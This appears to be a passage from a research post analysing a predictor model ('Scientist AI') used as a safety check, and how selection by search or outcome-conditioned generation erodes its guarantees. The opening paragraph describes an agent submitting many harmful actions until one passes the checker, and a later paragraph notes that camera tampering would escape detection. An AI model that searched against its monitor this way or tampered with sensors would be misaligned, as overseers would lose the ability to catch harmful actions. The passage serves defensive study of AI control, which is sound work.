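This makes Scientist AI suitable as a check on other systems, as long as those systems don't search for a way past it. Suppose the check wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000. If an agent submits 1,000 different harmful actions, and the errors are independent, at least one gets through 63% of the time. The agent has then applied ten bits of selection to the Predictor's mistakes. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover this failure, because it excludes adversarial questions and the failure may involve no deception by the Predictor.

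### The two requests compared

| Request | Who chooses the goal | Where the search happens | Selection | What a person can check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | No one | No search | None | The record of past forecasts |
| One what-if forecast | The person who will act | In that person's choice of action to ask about | None by the system | The action and its predicted result |
| Best of 1,000 what-if forecasts | Whoever defines "best" | In the program that compares them | About 10 bits | The chosen action and all 1,000 forecasts |
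| Outcome-conditioned generation | The user who states the outcome | Inside the model | log₂(1 / P(outcome)) bits | The generated actions |

The amount of selection is easier to see in a search, because the programmer decides how many forecasts to compare. In outcome-conditioned generation, it depends on how rare the outcome is, which the user may not know. Asking for the office worker to arrive on time applies 0.7 bits of selection, while asking for a ten-minute journey applies ten bits. The user can estimate the amount of selection by first asking for an ordinary forecast of the outcome's probability.

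The two methods also make different mistakes. In the gambling game, conditioning on a high reward selects the large gamble, while comparing average rewards avoids it. In the card game, however, conditioning won more often. A search also lacks the protection of the model's prior unless the program draws its candidates from a trusted distribution.

A user can combine the methods by having the model generate a path to the outcome, then asking for a what-if forecast of that path without specifying the result. This would expose a plan that depended on luck, such as the large gamble. It wouldn't expose tampering with the camera, because the forecast relies on the same camera.

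Repeating the check to choose among paths adds selection. If a program generates 1,000 paths to a one-in-1,000 outcome and carries out the one with the best forecast, it applies about 20 bits of selection in total. The improbability bound then gives no guarantee about harmful paths with a probability of one in a million or more, even though the model has made only honest predictions.
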